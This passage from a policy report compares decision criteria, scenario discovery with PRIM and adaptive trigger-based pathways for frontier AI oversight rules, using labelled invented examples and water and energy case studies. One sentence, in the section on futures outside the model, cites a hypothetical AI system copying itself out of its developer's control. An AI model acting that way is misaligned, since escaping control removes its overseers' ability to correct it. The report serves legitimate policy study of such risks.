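| Reporting only | 0 | 28 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Licensing | 30 | 28 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Triggered audits | 10 | 33 | 5 | 25 | 33 |
| Industry certifier | 40 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |

Licensing now ranks above triggered audits under minimax regret, with a maximum regret of 30 against 33, although neither rule's scores have changed. The ranking switches once the certifier's claimed score passes 85.

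Most people would expect a choice between two options not to depend on a third that they reject. Decision theorists call this condition independence from irrelevant alternatives. Minimax regret violates it, and did so in the original comparison, before the certifier arrived. If the legislature had compared only licensing and triggered audits, the largest regret would have been 20 for licensing and 25 for triggered audits, so licensing would have won. Triggered audits came first only because the comparison included reporting, which also lost.

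This failure lets people manipulate the choice. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable decoy can make any option win if that option is strictly best in at least one future. The decoy must do so well in that future that every existing rule's largest regret occurs there, where the favoured rule's regret is smallest. It must also do badly enough elsewhere to lose. A supporter of reporting, for example, could propose a scheme that scores 100 if progress is fast and the industry united, and 20 otherwise. Reporting would then win with a largest regret of 60, against 65 for both licensing and triggered audits. Any of the three rules can come first, depending on which options people add to the list. People can also change the result without meaning to. The companies behind the certifier would have helped to bring in licensing, which is presumably the rule many of them like least.

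Firms can also hold options back. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) studies a chooser who sees only the projects that a better-informed party proposes, and whose regret includes the good projects it never hears about. The chooser's best policy is to always accept a sufficiently good proposal, and to accept a weaker one with a probability that falls as the proposer's own gain rises. The chooser does better if the proposer may submit several projects instead of one. A regulator that asks companies which safeguards are feasible is in a similar position, but its problem is harder because a company could invent the certifier's 88, whereas Guo and Shmaya's proposer cannot invent a project.

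One reply is that regret is meant to depend on the alternatives, because voters and auditors will judge the legislature by what it could have had. If a certifier would have scored 88, triggered audits fell 33 points short. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic if the 88 is accurate, but a less convincing reason to change the law, since triggered audits would protect the public exactly as well as before.

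Another reply is to weaken the condition. The economist Jörg Stoye gave a set of axioms that imply minimax regret. Under one of them, a new option cannot change the choice among the old ones if, in every future, some old option is at least as good. The certifier is exempt only because it outperforms every old option in one future. Analysts can therefore check claims about a new option most carefully in the futures where it supposedly outperforms all the others.

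Analysts can also change the benchmark. Anderson and Zachary discuss measuring each rule against the median option in each future, which barely changes when one extreme option is added. In the example, triggered audits then stay in first place with or without the certifier, and their largest shortfall is 5 both times. But the ranking still depends on which rules are listed. Without reporting and the certifier, licensing beats triggered audits by 10 to 12.5. A fixed benchmark, such as the score that each future would bring with no new rule, removes this dependence, but the legislature then no longer learns how much better it could have done.

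Another result in the same paper applies to any continuous criterion that uses only regrets and never rewards a larger regret. If such a criterion satisfies independence and there are at least three options to compare, it must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some fixed set of probabilities. No repair can therefore give a legislature a regret criterion that both satisfies independence and avoids probabilities. The average, maximin, Hurwicz's rule and the threshold count all satisfy independence, because the analyst computes each oversight rule's score without looking at the other rules.

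If a legislature still prefers to score rules by regret, the simplest precaution is to also publish the results with each losing option removed in turn. In the example, this would show that licensing and triggered audits are close and that which one wins depends on the other options in the comparison.

### How wrong the best guess can be

Info-gap decision theory starts from a forecast and works outwards. Yakov Ben-Haim developed it for engineering problems such as the vibration of a beam with a crack of unknown size and position. The analyst picks a best-guess future s₀, a threshold t and a measure of distance between futures. The robustness radius is then

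radius(a) = the largest h such that u(a, s) ≥ t for every future s within distance h of s₀.

The preferred rule is the one with the largest radius, because the forecast can be furthest off before that rule fails.

Engineers normally use continuous distances, but in the four-future example it is enough to count the assumptions that turn out wrong. Suppose the best guess is slow progress with a split industry, and the threshold is 50. Reporting fails if progress is fast, and licensing fails if the industry unites, so each has a radius of 0. Triggered audits fail only if both happen, so they have a radius of 1, and a legislature using info-gap would choose them.

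This advantage disappears with any other best guess. If the legislature expects slow progress and a united industry, licensing fails even when the forecast is right, and reporting and triggered audits both fail at the first error in the forecast. If it expects fast progress and a united industry, no rule reaches 50, so the rules cannot be compared this way.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich focused on this dependence in his long campaign against info-gap, which he called "voodoo decision theory". He argued that under severe uncertainty the best guess is likely to be substantially wrong, so a test near it gives little information about the other possibilities, and the resulting radius is as doubtful as the guess. In the example, the radius of triggered audits would still be 1 if their score in the farthest future were 0 instead of 35. Mathematicians had long used such a radius, called a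 radius of stability, to study small disturbances around a known value. That problem differs from having a poor estimate and a vast range of alternatives.

He also argued that info-gap was not new, and proved that it is a special case of Wald's maximin. The formula contains a worst case because it requires the lowest score within distance h to stay above the threshold. Ben-Haim had emphatically denied that his method was a worst-case analysis.

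Defenders of info-gap reply that a true worst case over everything that might happen could be unboundedly bad, which a planner can't use. Info-gap sets no outer limit on the possibilities and looks for an acceptable result instead of the best worst case. Defenders also say that the estimate, however poor, is the best one available, so it is useful to know how wrong it can be before a plan fails. Ecologists have used the method this way for decisions about endangered species, where they have some knowledge but with large gaps.

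Sniedovich seems to be right about the mathematics, but this matters little in practice, because a maximin over a small neighbourhood and a maximin over all futures can recommend different rules. His criticism that info-gap is local matters a great deal. McPhail and colleagues accept it and exclude info-gap from their comparison of criteria as unsuited to deep uncertainty. They add that the method assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. The example makes the same assumption by counting one error about AI progress as equal to one error about the industry. In a test on a model resembling a water supply zone in Sussex, in southern England, info-gap also produced more expensive plans than a robust-optimisation method at every target level of robustness.

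For frontier AI, the two published growth rates discussed earlier, doubling every seven months and doubling every three and a half months, would centre the analysis on two quite different estimates. Info-gap shouldn't be the only test, but it is still useful to a government that has committed to an official forecast. It measures how far off that forecast can be before the chosen rule fails, and a minister can put that question to any adviser.

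### Comparisons on real planning problems

Most of the evidence on how often the choice of criterion matters in practice comes from water management. McPhail and colleagues applied ten criteria to three sets of plans. The first set had 72 ways to extend the water supply of southern Adelaide, in Australia, across 125 futures. The second had 19 policies for operating Lake Como, in Italy, across 28 climate projections. The third had 11 long-term flood protection plans for the Waas, an imaginary river based on a stretch of the Rhine delta, across 3,000 futures. For every two criteria, they calculated the percentage of pairs of plans that both criteria ranked in the same order.

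| Criteria compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and minimax regret | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Average and Hurwicz | 90 | 95 | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Average and maximin | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |

This is much more agreement than in the invented example, where the average and maximin disagree on every pair. Adelaide is the exception because many of its plans fell short of demand every year in the worst future, so maximin gave them the same score. Agreement was far lower for criteria that measure the shape of the distribution of scores. For Adelaide, the average agreed on only 9 per cent of pairs with a criterion that measures how peaked the distribution is.

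Despite these figures, the criteria could still choose different plans. The 72 Adelaide plans form 2,556 pairs, so even criteria that agree on 95 per cent of them rank almost 130 pairs differently, and some of those pairs could be at the top of the list. The published comparison also has no figures for the threshold count, which was the most unstable criterion in the invented example.

A more basic reason for caution about AI is that the usual criteria may disagree more about oversight rules than about water plans. McPhail and colleagues point out that if one plan beats another in every future, all these criteria rank the two the same way. They can disagree when each plan does better in some futures. A drought hurts most water plans at once, whereas a change in the large AI companies' attitudes might make licensing work but not help a reporting duty. Nobody has calculated this for real oversight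 rules, and the scores in the example were chosen to make the criteria disagree.

In other studies, the choice of criterion changed the decision. Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, used two regret criteria and two threshold criteria to compare drought plans for the Research Triangle, a fast-growing region of North Carolina. The plans combined restrictions on water use, transfers between utilities, and financial reserves or insurance. The regret criteria tended to agree with each other, but overall the choice of method led to substantially different plans.

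The utilities wanted reliability above 99 per cent, restrictions in fewer than 20 per cent of years and worst-case costs below 5 per cent. In *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (2016), a presentation by Reed and Herman, only the multivariate threshold criterion selected a plan that met all three requirements. That criterion had an obvious advantage because it was built on those requirements, but the result does show that a plan can rate as robust on a respectable measure and still not meet the requirements of the people who have to use it.

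Giuliani and Castelletti, who are also members of McPhail's team, compared five classical criteria in a study of Lake Como's operator. They found that an analyst who misjudges a decision maker's attitude to risk tends to underestimate how well the system will perform. Similarly, an analyst who models a regulator as a pure pessimist may conclude that a rule will perform worse than it would under the actual officials.

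Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared robustness criteria using plans for Europe's transition to cleaner energy and found no single best one. They advise analysts to use several, and to report the average and the spread separately. In the invented example, licensing averages 2.5 points more than triggered audits, but its scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 27.7 against 14.3. Legislators can more easily debate whether 2.5 points are worth nearly twice the spread if they see both numbers than if a formula has already combined them.

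A legislature that compares rules on several criteria still has to choose which criterion to follow. McPhail and colleagues suggest basing that choice on the consequences of failure. The worse they are, the more weight bad futures should get, while regret makes sense for people who worry about paying for protection that turns out to be unnecessary. In AI oversight, people involved in the same decision have different worries. Those who fear a catastrophe have reason to prefer maximin or a strict limit on harm, while opponents of needless licensing have reason to prefer regret, because it counts 30 points lost to overregulation the same as 30 points lost to an accident.

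Each rule in the example comes first by at least one criterion, so anyone who has seen the scores can pick the criterion that ranks their favourite first. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree on the criterion, any thresholds and the list of options before the analyst runs the model. They may find this easier than agreeing on a forecast, because none of them yet knows which rule those choices will favour.

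## Finding the futures in which a rule fails

A robustness score measures how well an oversight rule does across many futures, but not what goes wrong in the bad ones. Suppose a rule fails in 200 futures out of 1,000. If those 200 have nothing in common, the legislature can do little except try another rule, but if most of them combine a hostile industry with freely available models that nearly match the leading ones, it can change the rule to deal with that combination. Robust Decision Making (RDM) centers on finding such combinations and repairing the rule, as Bryant (2009) explains in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*.

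For AI, this is still a proposal. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a LessWrong post, argues for applying the methods to AI, and Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends RDM for governing frontier AI. But *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, another LessWrong post, reports that probabilistic AI forecasts have proliferated while no computational exploratory modelling has been done so far. The AI study described here and its numbers are therefore invented.

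### From a rule to a thousand results

The parties first frame the decision with the four lists of uncertainties, levers, relationships and measures. Suppose their candidate is a pre-release testing rule that covers every model above a set amount of computing power and bans the release of any model that fails. The analyst then gives each uncertain input a range of values.

| Input | Low end | High end |
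|---|---|---|
| Time in which the length of tasks AI can do doubles | 3 months | 24 months |
| Lead of the best closed models over the best open ones | 0 months | 20 months |
| Cost of compliance, as a share of a model's development cost | 0.1% | 10% |
| Serious incidents per year if there is no rule | 0.05 | 10 |
| Share of frontier developers that support the rule when it passes | 0% | 100% |

The range for capability growth covers both published rates and a marked slowdown. Anyone can download an open model's trained parameters, so nobody can recall the model once it is released. A ban on releasing a dangerous model can therefore protect the public only while closed models stay ahead of open ones.

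Next, the analyst samples futures from these ranges. Testing every combination of ten values for each of the five inputs would take 100,000 runs, and each additional input would multiply that by ten. A common shortcut is a Latin hypercube design. For 1,000 futures, the analyst divides each range into 1,000 equal slices, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of the five inputs at random. This tests every part of each range, though not every combination.

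The scale used for sampling also affects how many futures have frequent incidents. The highest incident rate in the range is 200 times the lowest. If the analyst samples the range evenly, about 90 per cent of the futures have more than one serious incident a year. If the analyst uses a logarithmic scale, which gives each doubling of the rate an equal share of the futures, 43 per cent do.

The analyst then runs the model once for each future. In one of them, open models trail by six months, there would be one serious incident every two years without the rule, and 30 per cent of developers support the rule. Suppose tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous models, and a new generation of models arrives every 12 months. Blocking a model helps for six months, until an open model can do the same things. That is half of each generation, so the rule prevents 40 per cent of incidents while it is in force.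 If weak support leads to repeal after four years, the rule prevents 0.8 of the five incidents expected over ten years, or 16 per cent.

For each future, the model records the share of incidents prevented (harm avoided), the average delay to useful products (innovation lost) and the number of years the rule stays in force. The last measure means little unless lobbying in the model responds to the rule.

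The parties set a threshold for failure. Here the rule fails if it prevents less than 20 per cent of serious incidents over ten years, so the future in which it prevents 16 per cent is a failure. The parties could also count a long delay or an early repeal as a failure, but a rule repealed after two years probably fails for different reasons than one that delays medical products. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, note that analysts can repeat the whole search for each outcome of interest, which keeps those causes separate.

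### Peeling away the successes

Scenario discovery is a statistical search for the few conditions that best describe the futures in which an option fails. The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It describes failures with a box, a set of limits on some of the inputs, such as "lead under nine months and support under 40 per cent".

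PRIM starts with a box that contains all 1,000 futures. At each step it can cut a thin slice, say a tenth of the futures still in the box, from the low or the high end of any one input. Five inputs give ten possible cuts, and PRIM makes the one that leaves the highest share of failures in the box. Suppose the 100 futures with the strongest industry support contain only two failures, and every other slice contains more. Removing that slice leaves 198 failures in 900 futures, which raises the share of failures from 20 to 22 per cent. PRIM then repeats the comparison on the remaining 900 futures. After 16 cuts about 185 futures are left, and after 22 cuts about 100.

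The method is "patient" because each cut removes so little that one poor choice does limited damage. Once further cuts stop helping, PRIM tries pasting thin slices back on, in case it cut too far. Each step produces a candidate box, and the analyst chooses among them with two measures:

density = failures in the box / all futures in the box

coverage = failures in the box / all failures

Suppose the search on the testing rule produces these boxes.

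| Box | Futures | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 100% |
| Lead under 9 months, support under 40% | 180 | 150 | 83% | 75% |
| Lead under 8 months, support under 25% | 100 | 92 | 92% | 46% |

The tighter box is a more reliable warning, since the rule fails in all but eight of its futures. But it leaves out 108 failures. If a legislature prepared only for the conditions in the tighter box, it would still face a failure in 12 per cent of the futures outside it, compared with 6 per cent for the wider box. The wider box is the better choice if a missed failure could be catastrophic. A legislature might prefer the tighter box if the repair is expensive and it wants to pay only where the rule would almost certainly fail.

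A density of 83 per cent means that the rule failed in that share of the sampled futures. The analyst chose the sample, so neither percentage is a forecast. If the range for the lead had run to 40 months instead of 20, only about 90 of 1,000 futures would have fallen in the wider box, and the rule would have seemed to fail much less often.

The box makes probabilities easier to use afterwards. Suppose a legislator will accept the testing rule if its chance of failing is at most 30 per cent. If she gives the wider box a probability of p, and the sampled failure rates hold inside and outside it, the chance of failure is 0.83p + 0.06(1 − p). This exceeds 30 per cent when p is above about 31 per cent. So instead of assigning a probability to each of the five inputs, she only has to judge whether the probability of a short lead together with weak support is above or below about 31 per cent.

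A box is useful only if people can understand it. Analysts usually measure interpretability, the third quality of a good box, by the number of inputs the box restricts. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use no more than three or four boxes, each with limits on two or three uncertainties. A box with limits on nine inputs might fit the failures well, but it would be too complex for a committee to debate.

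### A requirement for renewable energy

In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert applied PRIM to a policy proposal that renewable sources should supply 25 per cent of American electricity and motor fuel by 2025. Supporters wanted to reduce dependence on foreign oil, cut greenhouse gas emissions and create markets for new technology. But much of that technology was not yet on the market, so its cost was hard to estimate. *Managing Risks of Aggressive Policies to Promote Technology Transitions* (Lempert 2008) describes the RAND model behind their analysis.

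The model balanced supply and demand for electricity and motor fuel in 2025. The two markets were connected because both could use plant material (biomass), either in power stations or as biofuel. In each run, the model worked out the cost of renewable energy, replaced fossil fuels with it, and recalculated prices and demand. The supply of cheap biomass ranged from 450 million to 1,000 million tons, and the cost of producing biofuel ranged from $67 to $134 per unit.

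An analysis based on official federal assumptions estimated the extra spending on motor fuel at $68 billion. RAND instead ran 2,582 combinations of assumptions and got a wide range of results. Lempert traced the highest costs to expensive wind power, a small supply of cheap biomass, a high price for biomass beyond that supply, and consumers who barely cut their use as prices rose.

The 2010 article used a different set of 882 runs with nine uncertain inputs. Bryant and Lempert marked 89 of these runs as cases of interest. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis on their data, with small numerical differences. When PRIM finished peeling, its box held 45 runs, all of them of interest, a density of 100 per cent. But the box covered only 51 per cent of the 89 cases and restricted six inputs.

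Like Bryant and Lempert, the tutorial therefore goes back to an earlier box with limits on four inputs. Of its 87 runs, 67 were of interest, a density of 77 per cent, and its coverage was 75 per cent. A statistical check showed that one limit, on the cost of making fuel from cellulose, could easily be due to chance. Without that limit, the box held 95 runs, 68 of them of interest, which gave a density of 72 per cent and a coverage of 76 per cent.

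The three remaining conditions were a supply of cheap biomass below about 756 million tons, a price above about $150 a ton for further biomass, and fuel demand that responded weakly to price. These resemble the conditions that Lempert links to the highest costs, so the 89 cases were presumably the expensive ones. PRIM found no acceptable second box for the 21 cases left over, so almost a quarter of the cases of interest had no simple description. A report that presented only the first box would have left them out.

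Lempert also shows how the RAND team then revised the policy. They compared the original requirement with four alternatives: allowing unlimited corn ethanol, counting energy savings as renewable energy, doing both, and doing both with a safety valve, which usually relaxes such a requirement if compliance gets too expensive. The first two would reduce the country's need for scarce biomass, which had made the original requirement expensive.

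### When a box is the wrong shape

A PRIM box limits each input separately, but the failures of an oversight rule may not fit inside such limits. If developers fight the testing rule whenever its cost is high relative to their initial support for it, the boundary between success and failure runs diagonally. PRIM can only approximate a diagonal, either with one box that includes some successes and misses some failures or with several boxes arranged like a staircase. Ter Horst and colleagues built test shapes with tilted and curved edges to expose this weakness. They also blurred the edges, because in real models random events and tipping points mix successes and failures near the boundary.

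Some algorithms can cut diagonally, but their results are harder to explain. A condition such as "0.6 times compliance cost minus 0.4 times support is below 2.5" would mean little to most legislators. In a comparison by ter Horst and colleagues, one such algorithm did not outperform PRIM or CART, an older method that repeatedly splits the data in two.

CART's drawback is that it tends to produce many small boxes. On the renewable energy data, it made eight. The best two together covered 83 per cent of the cases of interest, but their combined density was only 57 per cent.

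PRIM can also stop too early. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, point out that it moves step by step towards higher density, so it may settle on a result that no small step improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. They suggest running it on many randomly altered versions of the data and combining the results. For an oversight rule, a simple precaution is to check whether the same conditions turn up when the analyst changes the slice size or draws a fresh set of futures.

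### Repairing the rule and showing the price

In the invented study, the testing rule fails mostly when open models are close behind and few developers support it. The legislature could require cloud companies to screen for dangerous uses of the open models they host, and pay part of the testing costs to win over hesitant developers. The analyst would then run the revised rule through the same 1,000 futures, so that a change in the results can't come from a different sample of futures.

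The original rule failed in 150 futures inside the wider box and 50 outside it. Suppose the revised rule still fails in 40 of those 150 and in all 50 of the others. It also fails in 25 futures where the original succeeded, because the cloud companies join the opposition and the legislature repeals the rule. Failures drop from 200 to 115, but some have a new cause, so the analyst runs scenario discovery again on the 115. The cycle continues until the parties can accept the remaining failures or run out of ideas for reducing them.

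Trying one repair at a time may miss good combinations. With ten possible computing thresholds, ten penalties, five review dates and four levels of subsidy, the rule has 2,000 versions, and testing each in 1,000 futures takes two million runs. Many-objective search reduces the number of runs. An algorithm starts with a varied group of versions, mixes and alters their settings, and discards each version that another dominates. One version dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

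| Version | Incidents prevented | Delay to products | Years in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 5 months | 6 |
| B | 38% | 2 months | 8 |
| C | 36% | 3 months | 7 |

These invented figures are averages, but any of the robustness criteria could be used instead. Version B dominates C, so the algorithm drops C. It keeps A and B because neither is better on every objective. The parties can then see that choosing A over B prevents a further 7 per cent of incidents, but adds three months of delay and takes two years off the rule's time in force. The search doesn't determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

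It also removes the need to decide in advance how many months of delay equal one prevented incident. But with many measures, few versions dominate others, so the legislature may get hundreds of options. Whoever then picks the handful that the parties see has a good deal of influence over the outcome.

The same kind of search can improve scenario discovery. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, observes that a good box needs high coverage, density and interpretability, but PRIM maximises only density and leaves the analyst to consider the other two when choosing a box afterwards. Searching for boxes that do well on all three can find some that PRIM misses.

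The EMA Workbench, a free Python library by Kwakkel, lets analysts run their own model across sampled futures and then apply PRIM or CART to the results. According to ter Horst and colleagues, it contains the most widely used version of PRIM. A lack of software has therefore not held back a study of AI rules, but analysts would still have to supply a model of how developers, regulators and dangerous capabilities affect one another.

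### Futures outside the model

PRIM can only search the futures that the analyst sampled. If the model leaves out a cause of failure, running it more times will not reveal that cause.

The renewable energy study had gaps of this kind. Lempert's list of uncertain inputs includes the cost of solar thermal plants, which make electricity from the sun's heat, but has no entry for photovoltaic panels. No search of those runs could therefore have found a future in which panels became cheap. By 2025, panels supplied far more American electricity than solar thermal plants did. Lempert also acknowledges that the model did not address incentives to develop new technologies, although creating markets for them was one of the policy's aims.

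Such omissions are common even in fields with long experience of modelling. Trutnevyte, Guivarch and colleagues (2016) found in *Reinvigorating the Scenario Technique to Expand Uncertainty Consideration* that the great majority of climate and energy studies built on a handful of scenarios capture only some future uncertainties.

The invented AI model assumes that harm begins when a developer releases an AI system. If harm can begin with internal use, the testing rule may fail in many of the 800 futures that the analyst marked as successes, which could reverse the conclusion. The model also treats incidents as separate events, whereas Kolt and colleagues stress that risks can cascade through connected systems. Mengesha gives examples of events for which current company safety policies have no explicit triggers, such as a cyberattack that disables safety controls in biological laboratories,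 or an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself.

One response is to build a rival model for each group in the dispute about licensing. The analyst would run the testing rule through 1,000 futures in each model and treat the choice of model as one more input that PRIM can cut on. If the rule failed in 200 futures in the model where the danger comes from careless release, 700 where it comes from internal use and 350 where development moves abroad, the parties would learn that their dispute over internal use matters more than the one over growth rates. This helps only with disagreements that someone has thought to model, and three models by the same team may all leave out the same thing.

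Analysts therefore also bring in people who will challenge the framing. Opponents of a rule are useful because they have a motive to find cases its designers overlooked. The software has to be fast for this to work in a meeting. Ter Horst and colleagues want an answer within seconds, or perhaps tens of seconds, so that participants can suggest a change and see its effect while they are still discussing it.

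Written stories can also uncover causes missing from the model, because an author doesn't need an equation for each step. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a proposal by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, and claims that many proposals run into difficulties at that point. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* contains five hand-built scenarios for frontier AI, along with the public's reactions to them. Five stories can't show how often a rule fails or where its limits are, but one of them may contain an event the model lacks. The analyst can then add the event and repeat the runs.

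Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a permanent library of scenarios. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios and update them after drills and real incidents. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for responding to each one. The proposal is meant for coordinating in a crisis, but an analyst could also use the library to look for omissions in a model, and use the filed plans in place of some guesses about how companies behave.

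People can only identify dangers that they know about and are willing to mention. Many of the people who know about the dangers of frontier AI work for its developers, who may have commercial reasons to keep quiet. For example, an analyst modelling capability growth would have needed the material that Anthropic kept out of METR's report.

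## Rules that tighten or loosen as evidence arrives

An analyst can't sample every possible future. A legislature can protect itself against some of what the analyst missed by deciding in advance how its rule will change as evidence arrives.

A static robust rule stays the same and does acceptably in most of the futures tested. An adaptive rule starts with a modest requirement, and the statute sets out what officials will monitor and which results will tighten or loosen the requirement. *Adapt or Perish* (2015) gives two reasons a static rule can fail even if planners tested it against a range of futures: the actual future may lie outside that range, and conditions keep changing after the planners choose the rule.

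Robust and adaptive methods overlap. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, count Robust Decision Making among the adaptive methods because its plans often include monitoring and a fallback. Those measures protect one basic plan, whereas with other methods, planners prepare several sequences of rules and choose between them based on later events.

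### Planning the changes in advance

Dynamic Adaptive Planning is one of the methods that protect a basic plan. Planners write the plan, list the ways it could fail, and act on some of them immediately. Suppose the plan requires AI developers to file reports. Small developers will almost certainly struggle with the paperwork, so the government gives them free reporting software. Developers may also file unreliable reports, so the government starts training auditors in case it needs them. It can also try to influence events, for example by paying for research into better tests.

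For the remaining risks, the planners choose signposts and triggers. A signpost is an indicator that officials monitor, and a trigger is the value of that indicator at which a prepared change takes effect.

Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways also plans the order of the later steps. Planners look for each measure's tipping point, the condition under which it no longer meets its objective. One dike might be high enough for a one-metre rise in sea level and another for two metres. Forecasts are then needed only to estimate when the sea will reach those levels. This appealed to the Dutch government because new national climate scenarios in 2006 had forced it to update plans based on the old ones. AI forecasts change much more often than climate scenarios, so a statute tied to a tipping point would need fewer amendments than one tied to a date.

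An invented pathway for AI oversight could run from reporting to audits to licensing.

| Rule in force | Tipping point | Signpost | What happens at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Officials can no longer rely on developers' reports | Share of reported test results that a public laboratory cannot reproduce | Above 10% in a year, independent audits become compulsory |
| Audits | Checking after the fact is too slow to prevent serious harm | Length of software task that the best model completes half the time | At a value set well below 160 hours, officials begin the change to licensing |
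| Licensing | Licences cost more than the protection is worth | Licence refusals and growth in task length | After three years with no refusals and no growth, audits replace licensing |

The order of the steps affects how fast the legislature can move. Audits train people whom a licensing office could later hire, so licensing would take longer to set up if the legislature skipped audits. The planners can also prepare shortcuts, such as going straight from reporting to licensing after a serious incident. They map all the permitted routes like metro lines, which shows where a choice made now would rule out a later one.

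### Setting the trigger early enough

A stricter rule takes effect some time after a signpost reaches its trigger. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore work back from the tipping point, subtracting the time needed to study, prepare and introduce the next measure, to find the latest date for a decision. The signal should come before that date.

Suppose licensing has to be in force by the time a model can complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a working month. If task length grows exponentially, then

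trigger = level of concern / 2^(lead time / doubling time).

If enacting licensing takes 18 months, task length grows about 6-fold in the meantime at a doubling time of seven months, and about 23-fold at a doubling time of four months, which is close to the faster of the published rates. For licensing to be in force by the time task length reaches 160 hours, the trigger has to be set at about 27 hours in the first case and about 7 hours in the second.

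| Delay between trigger and licensing | Trigger if doubling takes 7 months | Trigger if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 27 hours | 7 hours |
| 24 months | 15 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 6 months | 88 hours | 57 hours |

The 24-month row allows for officials who test models only every six months, since a model could pass the trigger just after a test.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. With an 18-month delay, the legislature should already have started on licensing if growth is fast, but could still wait if growth is slow. The confidence interval around the estimate is wide enough to include the triggers for both growth rates, so it is also unclear whether either trigger has been reached.

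The legislature has to choose a trigger without knowing the growth rate, but it can compare the two possible mistakes. If it sets the trigger at 7 hours and growth turns out to be slow, licensing starts about 13 months before it is needed. If it sets the trigger at 27 hours and growth is fast, licensing starts almost eight months late, when models can already do tasks of about 600 hours. A legislature that expects serious harm soon after the 160-hour mark would choose the lower trigger, while one that considers the mark arbitrary might prefer the higher trigger to avoid the extra year of licensing.

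A better option is to shorten the delay. If the legislature passes the licensing law now but suspends it until officials confirm that the trigger has been reached, the remaining delay might be six months. The two growth rates then imply triggers of 88 and 57 hours. The higher trigger is only about one and a half times the lower, whereas 27 hours is almost four times 7. However, METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so a conditional law would also need harder tests.

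A law doesn't help if nobody can apply it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing take years. If the government starts hiring only after the trigger, a suspended licensing law could still take longer than 18 months to work.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts that track outside conditions, such as sea level, from those that track results, such as flood damage. Outside conditions usually give an earlier and clearer signal, while results are more convincing to the people who have to act. In AI, capability tests are comparable to sea level and serious incidents to flood damage. Incidents would persuade almost any legislature, but a signpost triggered only by a catastrophe can't help prevent the first one.

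The Dutch Delta Programme, which prepares the Netherlands for floods and droughts, has looked for signposts between these extremes. Its planners chose to track how often storm surge barriers close and how often an alarm warns that they may have to. Alarms are more frequent than closures, so a trend should show up sooner in the alarms. An AI regulator could similarly count near misses, such as misuse attempts that the developer blocked.

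Any signpost can give a false alarm or miss a real danger. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build unnoticed. A regulator can trade one error for the other by combining tests. Suppose it has three tests with independent errors, each of which gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when growth is slow and misses the danger 20 per cent of the time when growth is fast. The combined rates of false alarms and missed dangers then depend on how many tests have to agree.

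| Licensing starts if | False alarms | Missed alarms | Average score, slow growth | Average score, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one test signals danger | 27% | 1% | 51 | 60 |
| At least two signal danger | 3% | 10% | 55 | 57 |
| All three signal danger | 0.1% | 49% | 55 | 45 |

The scores in the last two columns come from the example of the two legislators, in which reporting with a licensing trigger scored 55 if growth was slow and 60 if it was fast. Those two scores apply only if the trigger works perfectly. After a missed alarm, the rule remains a reporting duty and scores 30, and after a false alarm it scores 40, the same as licensing. Requiring two tests to agree lowers the score only slightly in either future. But an analyst who follows Wald's worst-case criterion would treat a missed alarm as a separate future, and by that standard the adaptive rule is no better than reporting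 alone.

The doubtful assumption is that the three tests fail independently. If all three miss the same kind of dangerous ability, requiring two to agree achieves almost nothing.

Rules can also limit the damage from errors by responding in proportion to the strength of the signal. Haasnoot and colleagues would use weak signals to start research and prepare people for a change, and save expensive measures for strong ones. When the Delta Programme's experts saw signs that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios assumed, the programme at first commissioned more research and left its building schedule unchanged. For AI, regulators could start hiring licensing staff after a result above 7 hours but wait for a stronger signal before introducing licensing, so that a false alarm would cost some salaries.

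### A limit for a developer that learns in private

A trigger based on tests works only if officials can see the danger, but developers may know of harms that no public test reveals. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, work out the best rule for a regulator in this position.

In their model, a new technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at the start nobody knows which. A developer can raise the level of development, l, but cannot lower it. For AI, l could be the computing power used to train a model. The developer may learn about the harms along the way, but the regulator sees only the level and doesn't know whether, what or how fast the developer will learn. The regulator can only announce the total payment the developer will owe for stopping at each level, and the developer then stops where it expects to do best.

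For each payment scheme, Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the way of learning that would leave the regulator worst off. They then choose the scheme with the best worst result, which is Wald's criterion again. This scheme charges a fixed fee to take part, nothing for further development up to a hard limit, and a prohibitive amount beyond it.

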